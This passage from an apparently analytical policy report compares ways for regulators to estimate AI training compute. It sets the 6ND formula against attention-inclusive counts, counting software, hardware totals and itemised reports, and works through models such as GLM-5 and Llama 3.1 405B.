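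They also round the factor of 1.18 up to 20% and propose that developers need not track training techniques in detail if these add up to less than 20% of the total. If regulators applied the same limit to attention, they would exempt Llama 3.1 405B, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3. GLM-5 would be right at the limit, and MiniMax-M2, at 24%, would be above it.

### Which omitted operations add capability

If the purpose of a threshold is to identify capable models, regulators have most reason to count operations that make a model better. The operations that 6ND can omit differ a great deal in this respect:

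| Operations | Do they affect the trained model? | Does more of them improve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to earlier tokens | Yes | Somewhat, mainly on long inputs |
| Comparisons that the mask cancels | No | No |
| Output layer | Yes | Probably little, since its size depends on the vocabulary |
| Extra prediction heads | Yes | Somewhat |
| Generating text for reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes, often considerably |
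| Recomputing activations | No | Only indirectly, by saving memory or time |

The number of attention operations is a poor guide to capability, even though attention is essential to these models. In grouped-query experiments by Chen and colleagues, a model with a quarter as many query heads reached the same loss with far fewer operations. The benefits of long training sequences may also level off quickly, as they did for Mellum2 after about 30 billion tokens. GLM-5's longer-sequence stages used about 50 times as many tokens, so much of their attention computation may have added little, although the two models differ too much for a direct comparison.

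The text that models generate for reinforcement learning is a stronger reason to count more than 6ND does. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, and they note that this produced a disproportionately large improvement. They also describe AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it, so a formula that counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute.

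Counting attention could also influence how developers design models. Erben and colleagues warn that thresholds encourage techniques that need less compute. A developer close to a threshold could switch some layers to sliding windows, which would lower the fuller count but leave 6ND unchanged. In the TransformerLS tests above, such a model did almost as well as one with full attention. The developer could therefore avoid the rules with a nearly as capable model, although training it would also use less compute.

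### Five options for regulators

Regulators could keep 6ND as it is, keep it with a corrected test for when it is valid, require an attention term, accept the output of a program that counts operations, or use a hardware-based total as a cross-check. The table compares these options for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta trained mostly on short sequences; GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model with long training stages; and TransformerLS, a hybrid with a window of 128 tokens and training sequences of 32,000 tokens.

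The percentages show how far each estimate is from a causal count that treats every layer according to its type. They exclude recomputation and cover only pre-training.

| Estimate | Llama 3.1 405B | GLM-5 | TransformerLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6ND | −5% | −20% | −22% |
| 6ND with a width test | −5% | −20% | test rejects 6ND |
| Attention term in every layer, causal count | 0% | 0% | +63% |
| Attention term in every layer, full count | +5% | +20% | +147% |
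| PyTorch's counter | +7% | +27% | +175% |
| Hardware-based total, if off by a factor of 1.4 | −29% to +40% | −29% to +40% | −29% to +40% |

Keeping 6ND works well for Llama. For the other two models, the omitted operations add 25% and 28% to the reported figure. Both increases are within the Commission's margin but leave almost no room for other errors.

**A validity test based on length and width** would correct footnote 13 in the Commission's guidelines. For example, providers could use 6ND only if the mean training length divided by (12 × width) is less than 30%. This test correctly rejects 6ND for Model C, the small dense model in the Commission's annex. But it wrongly accepts 6ND for MiniMax-M2, predicting an omission of 22% when the actual figure is 32%. It also wrongly rejects 6ND for TransformerLS, where the actual omission is 28%, because the test assumes full attention in every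 layer.

The test fails for these models because it doesn't account for mixture-of-experts layers, extra-wide heads or sliding windows. A test that did would need the same inputs as the attention term, so providers would still have to collect those inputs, even if they didn't have to report them.

**A mandatory attention term** is the most accurate option for models with full attention, if the rule specifies the causal count. The full count would put GLM-5's pre-training above the EU's threshold. For hybrid models, the rule would have to let developers calculate each layer separately, and regulators would have to understand each new type of attention.

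**A counting program** bases its count on the model the developer actually trains. However, because of its weaknesses, PyTorch's current counter would put GLM-5's pre-training at 1.09 × 10^25 FLOP. The table's figure for TransformerLS assumes the software creates the windows by masking full attention. Regulators would have to specify a version with better formulas, and someone would have to maintain it.

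Erben and colleagues prefer a hardware-based total and suggest letting developers give average figures instead of logs for each chip. This method cannot easily separate out activities that the rules exclude, and it misses compute that a developer buys through another company's model. As a cross-check, it is too rough to reveal the omission in any of the three models, but it could reveal a large overestimate, such as one caused by using the full count for every layer of TransformerLS.

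Independent measurements cannot yet replace these estimates. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. Cloud companies' billing records are available now, but they cover only one company at a time and miss chips that developers own. NVIDIA's H100 chips already have counters for floating-point operations, but engineers designed these for debugging, and a determined developer could probably interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

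The options also differ in what developers have to disclose, how much work they need and how well they would adapt to new models:

| Option | What the regulator sees | Work for the developer | Adapts to new designs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6ND | Active parameters and tokens | Almost none | Poorly |
| 6ND with a width test | The same, plus a yes or no | Must calculate the mean training length | Poorly |
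| Mandatory attention term | Layers, head width and sequence lengths, or only the result | A short calculation for each training stage | Only if the rule allows a separate count for each layer |
| Counting program | The total and the program's settings | One measured step at each sequence length | Yes, if someone updates the formulas |
| Hardware-based total | Chips, running time and utilisation | Low, because developers keep these records | Yes |

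### Itemised reports instead of a fixed formula

Casper and colleagues propose a different approach. Developers would explain how they calculated their total in a report that regulators could audit, much as companies submit financial accounts. For each activity, such as pre-training or fine-tuning, the report would:

- describe the activity and its purpose;
- explain any reliance on open resources, and whether the activity served only to reduce risk;
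- justify any estimates;
- show the calculation and the resulting total.

Without prescribing a formula, a regulator could then see whether and how a developer had counted attention. For example, GLM-5's stage at 131,072 tokens would have its own entry, showing that attention there took several times as much compute as the 6ND rule counts. The list of items does not mention sequence lengths or types of attention, so regulators would need to ask for them in their reporting template. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators publish such templates, along with acceptable methods and margins of error, and revise their standards every three to six months.

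They acknowledge that detailed reports could burden developers and regulators, and that sharing sensitive information with regulators creates a security risk. The burden could be considerable if many models cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues' forecasts of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP ranged from 25 to 2,007 across three dates up to August 2026. A report cannot prove that its figures are true, but it gives an auditor something specific to check.

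The industry respondents want more flexibility than this. In *Key concerns*, they point out that no standard method exists for measuring training compute, which makes developers' figures hard to compare. They want the AI Office to support international work on a standard and, until one exists, to accept robust estimates from companies that are prepared to explain them. Orrick reports that the final guidelines kept both ways of estimating compute and added the 30% margin, which comes close to what the respondents asked for. In the long term, the respondents would prefer testing what models can do to counting operations.

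Regulators could limit the burden by asking for the extra calculation only when it could change the result. Adding attention can only raise an estimate, so a model whose 6ND figure is already above a threshold needs no correction, except for a small overcount if N includes a separate embedding table. If a model's 6ND figure is below half the threshold, the omitted operations would have to more than double it to reach the threshold, and attention doesn't come close to doing that in any of the five open models.

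Regulators could require only developers whose 6ND figure is between half the threshold and the threshold to count attention and the output layer, layer by layer if necessary. GLM-5's pre-training, at 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, would be in this range for the EU. Kimi K2 and MiniMax-M2 would be below it, and Llama 3.1 405B would be above the threshold. Developers would still have to separately count the text they generate for reinforcement learning. The Commission could add this rule without changing the AI Act, since it can amend its guidelines when experience shows a need.
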